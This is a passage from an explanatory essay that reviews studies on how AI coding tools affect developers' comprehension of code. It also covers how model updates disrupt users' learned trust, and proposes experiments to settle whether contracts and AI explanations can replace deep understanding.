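Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, in fields including telecoms, defence, banking and government. One concern the practitioners raised was whether anyone still understands a whole system as AI-generated components accumulate. A leader of a national digital platform, where about 94% of development staff use AI tools daily, described a "loss of architectural visibility" that makes faults harder to trace. An interviewee in financial analytics described bugs hidden in large codebases that grow faster than people can follow. The same person expected senior engineers to gain most from AI, because junior ones often can't judge what it produces. If companies then train fewer juniors, they could eventually run short of engineers able to judge AI output.

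Another interviewee told of engineers who gave an underwater vehicle more autonomy without first repeating its controlled tests. In a later test, the $5 million vehicle went off course after the third obstacle and set off its emergency shutdown. This is a good example of skipped re-verification, but weak evidence that the engineers no longer understood the vehicle, since they may have understood it well and taken a risk.

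Bosch and colleagues chose their interviewees for variety and didn't test what anyone understood. Their study shows that experienced people in different industries worry about opaque systems, but it can't show how common such systems are or whether AI made them worse.

### Experiments on programmers' comprehension

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) measured understanding directly in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*. Their 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java program without AI, produced another with a chatbot, and only read the task description for a third. They didn't know that a comprehension test would follow. The researchers then planted four errors in each participant's own two programs and five in a prepared solution to the third task, and asked the participant to find them without help.

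| | Wrote the code | Produced it with a chatbot | Had never seen the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Estimated time per error found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |

People who had worked with the chatbot knew their code less well than if they had written it themselves, but much better than they knew a stranger's code. The difference in time per error between the first two columns was statistically significant, though not by much (p = 0.043).

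The chatbot also cut the average writing time from 24 minutes 41 seconds to 14 minutes 31 seconds, but participants later spent 30 seconds longer searching. At that rate, they would have to return to the code about 20 times to lose the ten minutes they had saved. This calculation ignores the errors they missed, and it applies to one short piece of code that they had produced in the same session. The result could be very different for a large system after six months.

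Participants didn't obviously use the saved time to check their work more thoroughly. Ten said they had only skimmed the generated code, and one summed up the approach as "tests pass, zap, done". Those who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood significantly less.

An agent that edits files directly leaves even less of the writing to its user. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, randomly assigned 54 computer science students to build a small game website with either such an agent or a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent's users finished faster and met more of the requirements, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on 12 questions about their own code. The agent had shown them every edit and summarised its work, but this didn't make up for how little of the code they had written themselves.

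The students then had to extend their websites using only the chatbot. Those who had previously used the agent did slightly better, but mainly because they started with better websites. After adjusting for that, they did worse. They also scored lower on three of the four types of comprehension question. The exception was questions about the effects of changing a piece of the code, which are probably the closest to what a maintainer needs to know. The agent's users therefore understood their code less completely, but the evidence that they were worse at predicting the effects of a change is weaker.

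In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin studied learning rather than maintenance. They had 52 developers learn an unfamiliar programming library and randomly gave some of them an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for the others. Oertel and colleagues note that scores were lower especially among developers who had the assistant write code for them.

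Other results are mixed. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested 55 students and found that 85% of those who worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code straight afterwards, compared with 48% of those who used it. Remembering a line is only a small part of understanding a program, though. Oertel and colleagues also cite an experiment with 21 participants that found no major difference in comprehension, and one with 15 in which GitHub Copilot helped people do more but did not improve their understanding of the existing code.

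The experiments make it fairly likely that people who delegate more of the coding know less about the resulting code soon afterwards. Most participants were students working on small programs, and the AI tools were much weaker than current ones. Better tools could increase the effect. Five of Oertel and colleagues' participants said their own mistakes while programming had taught them where to look for errors later, and people whose agent rarely needs correcting have fewer chances to learn this way.

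### When an update breaks what users have learned

Users also build a working theory of a system. They learn which answers to trust and which to check, and an update can make that knowledge wrong.

Suppose an employee at the refund shop decides 100 requests with advice from a model. The old model is right about 80 of them and wrong about the 20 that involve store credit. The employee knows this, decides those 20 alone, and gets all 100 right. A new model is right about 90, but its ten mistakes are all in requests without store credit, where the employee has learned to trust the advice. The employee follows the ten wrong answers and now gets only 90 requests right, even though the new model is more accurate than the old one.

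Bansal and colleagues demonstrated this effect in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). People judged whether objects were defective, with advice from a simulated AI whose errors followed a pattern they could learn. When an update made the AI more accurate but moved its errors, the joint performance of person and AI got worse. The researchers proposed measuring an update's compatibility as

C = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right)

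In the refund example, C is 70/80, or 0.875. Another model could also get 90 requests right by keeping the old model's 80 correct answers and fixing half of the store-credit cases. Its compatibility would be 1, and the employee would still get all 100 right.

The experiment used a simple, artificial task, and people can relearn when to trust a system, so the harm may be temporary. How long it lasts probably depends on how quickly they discover the new mistakes. The employee might find out about a wrongly refused refund only if the customer complains.

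Users also learn how an agent works, as well as how often it is right. Someone who knew that Claude Code usually read the relevant files before editing might have stopped checking, and would have been unprepared when, in the spring of 2026, it began editing sooner. Users may also depend on behaviour that nobody promised them. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) notes that users of live systems often rely on quirks that the tests don't cover. An update can therefore satisfy every rule in a behaviour contract and still break something users expect.

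The refund shop could reduce the problem by telling employees what has changed. Running both versions on the same cases already shows which requests only the old model handled correctly. If most of those requests are of one kind, a short warning about that kind would be more useful than telling employees that the new model is more accurate overall.

### Relying on contracts and AI explanations

Programmers have always depended on code they don't understand. Hardly any of them read the machine instructions that a compiler produces. One of Bosch and colleagues' interviewees, who develops crew-planning software for airlines, said that airlines have used opaque optimisation software for decades and judge it by its results. On this view, developers need to know what each component must do and how it connects to the others, and an AI can explain the code if they need to know more.

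There is some good evidence that developers may not need to understand all the code they maintain. Human reviewers missed the Claude Code fault that kept deleting the agent's reasoning, while Claude Opus 4.7 later found it when given the relevant code. Large rewrites have also succeeded without anyone studying every line. Willison (2026) quotes the creator of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, on a rewrite of about 535,000 lines in 11 days. Bun's existing tests could check the new version because they were written in a separate language. Bun's creator spent most of those days reading the output of the agents' workflows and having Claude correct the process when it went wrong. This required a close understanding of the process that produced and checked the code, rather than of each line.

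Anthropic took a similar approach with the software that connects customers to its models. Claude wrote a first version of the core in about a week, and checking it was harder. The company used the old system as the standard, and teams of Claude agents tracked down where the new version behaved differently. This works well when an old system exists but helps less with a new feature, and matching the old behaviour doesn't show which quirks were intentional. Engineer's Codex, which is enthusiastic about such rewrites, concedes that agents miss an old system's hidden behaviour.

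AI may also get developers to write down more of what they know. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft and found that they were putting tacit knowledge into words so that AI tools could use it as context and standards. Choudhuri also warns that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so developers still have to judge that work.

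InfoQ's article argues that teams can delegate routine work, but that people should share an understanding of the most complex parts and of the places where components meet. A written interface between components often leaves out important behaviour. For example, it may list the fields in a refund request without specifying what happens if the shop sends the same request twice after a network failure. The payment company could ignore the duplicate or pay the customer again.

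The case for relying on contracts is strongest for a component whose job people can state and test, and much weaker when the contract itself is wrong. The refund shop's old rule allowed two payments of $70 for one coat, and an AI could have explained the code perfectly without revealing that the shop didn't want this. To catch the mistake, someone had to know what the limit was for. Naur's newcomers had a similar difficulty, because they could look up any part of the design but didn't recognise which part solved their problem.

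### Evidence that would settle the question

The experiments described above took away the AI, or at least the stronger tool, before testing comprehension. This is a sensible way to measure what people have learned, but someone who expects developers always to have AI available could still dismiss the results as irrelevant.

A fairer test would have teams maintain the same system for several months in one of two ways, assigned at random. Some teams would design and explain the important changes themselves, and the others would work from contracts and ask an AI about the code when necessary. Every team would then make a routine change to one component, fix a fault involving several components, and meet a new requirement that nobody foresaw when writing the contracts. All the teams would keep their AI tools, but the researchers would plant errors in some of the AI's explanations. They would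 measure how long each repair took, what else it broke, and how often a team accepted a false explanation.

If the teams that relied on contracts did as well as the other teams on all three problems, there would be little reason to insist on deeper understanding. If they did as well only on the routine change, InfoQ's middle position would look right. A second round with new staff would test Naur's claim more directly, because the newcomers would have the contracts, the records and an AI to explain them, but no access to the original developers.

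A useful experiment would also include developers who had always worked with AI. Toub and Bun's author were experienced engineers, so their rewrites show what AI can do for people who already know how to judge code. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that current data on AI adoption captures how people use existing skills far better than how they form new ones. It also cautions that the evidence so far doesn't prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

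Companies could gather weaker evidence now. InfoQ suggests tracking how long new employees take to contribute to a system's design, and how many approved changes received no substantive comments. GitHub could compare both figures before and after the Copilot rewrite. New employees might contribute quickly just by passing on an AI's suggestions, so it would help to ask them to explain a change in their own words and predict what else it would affect.
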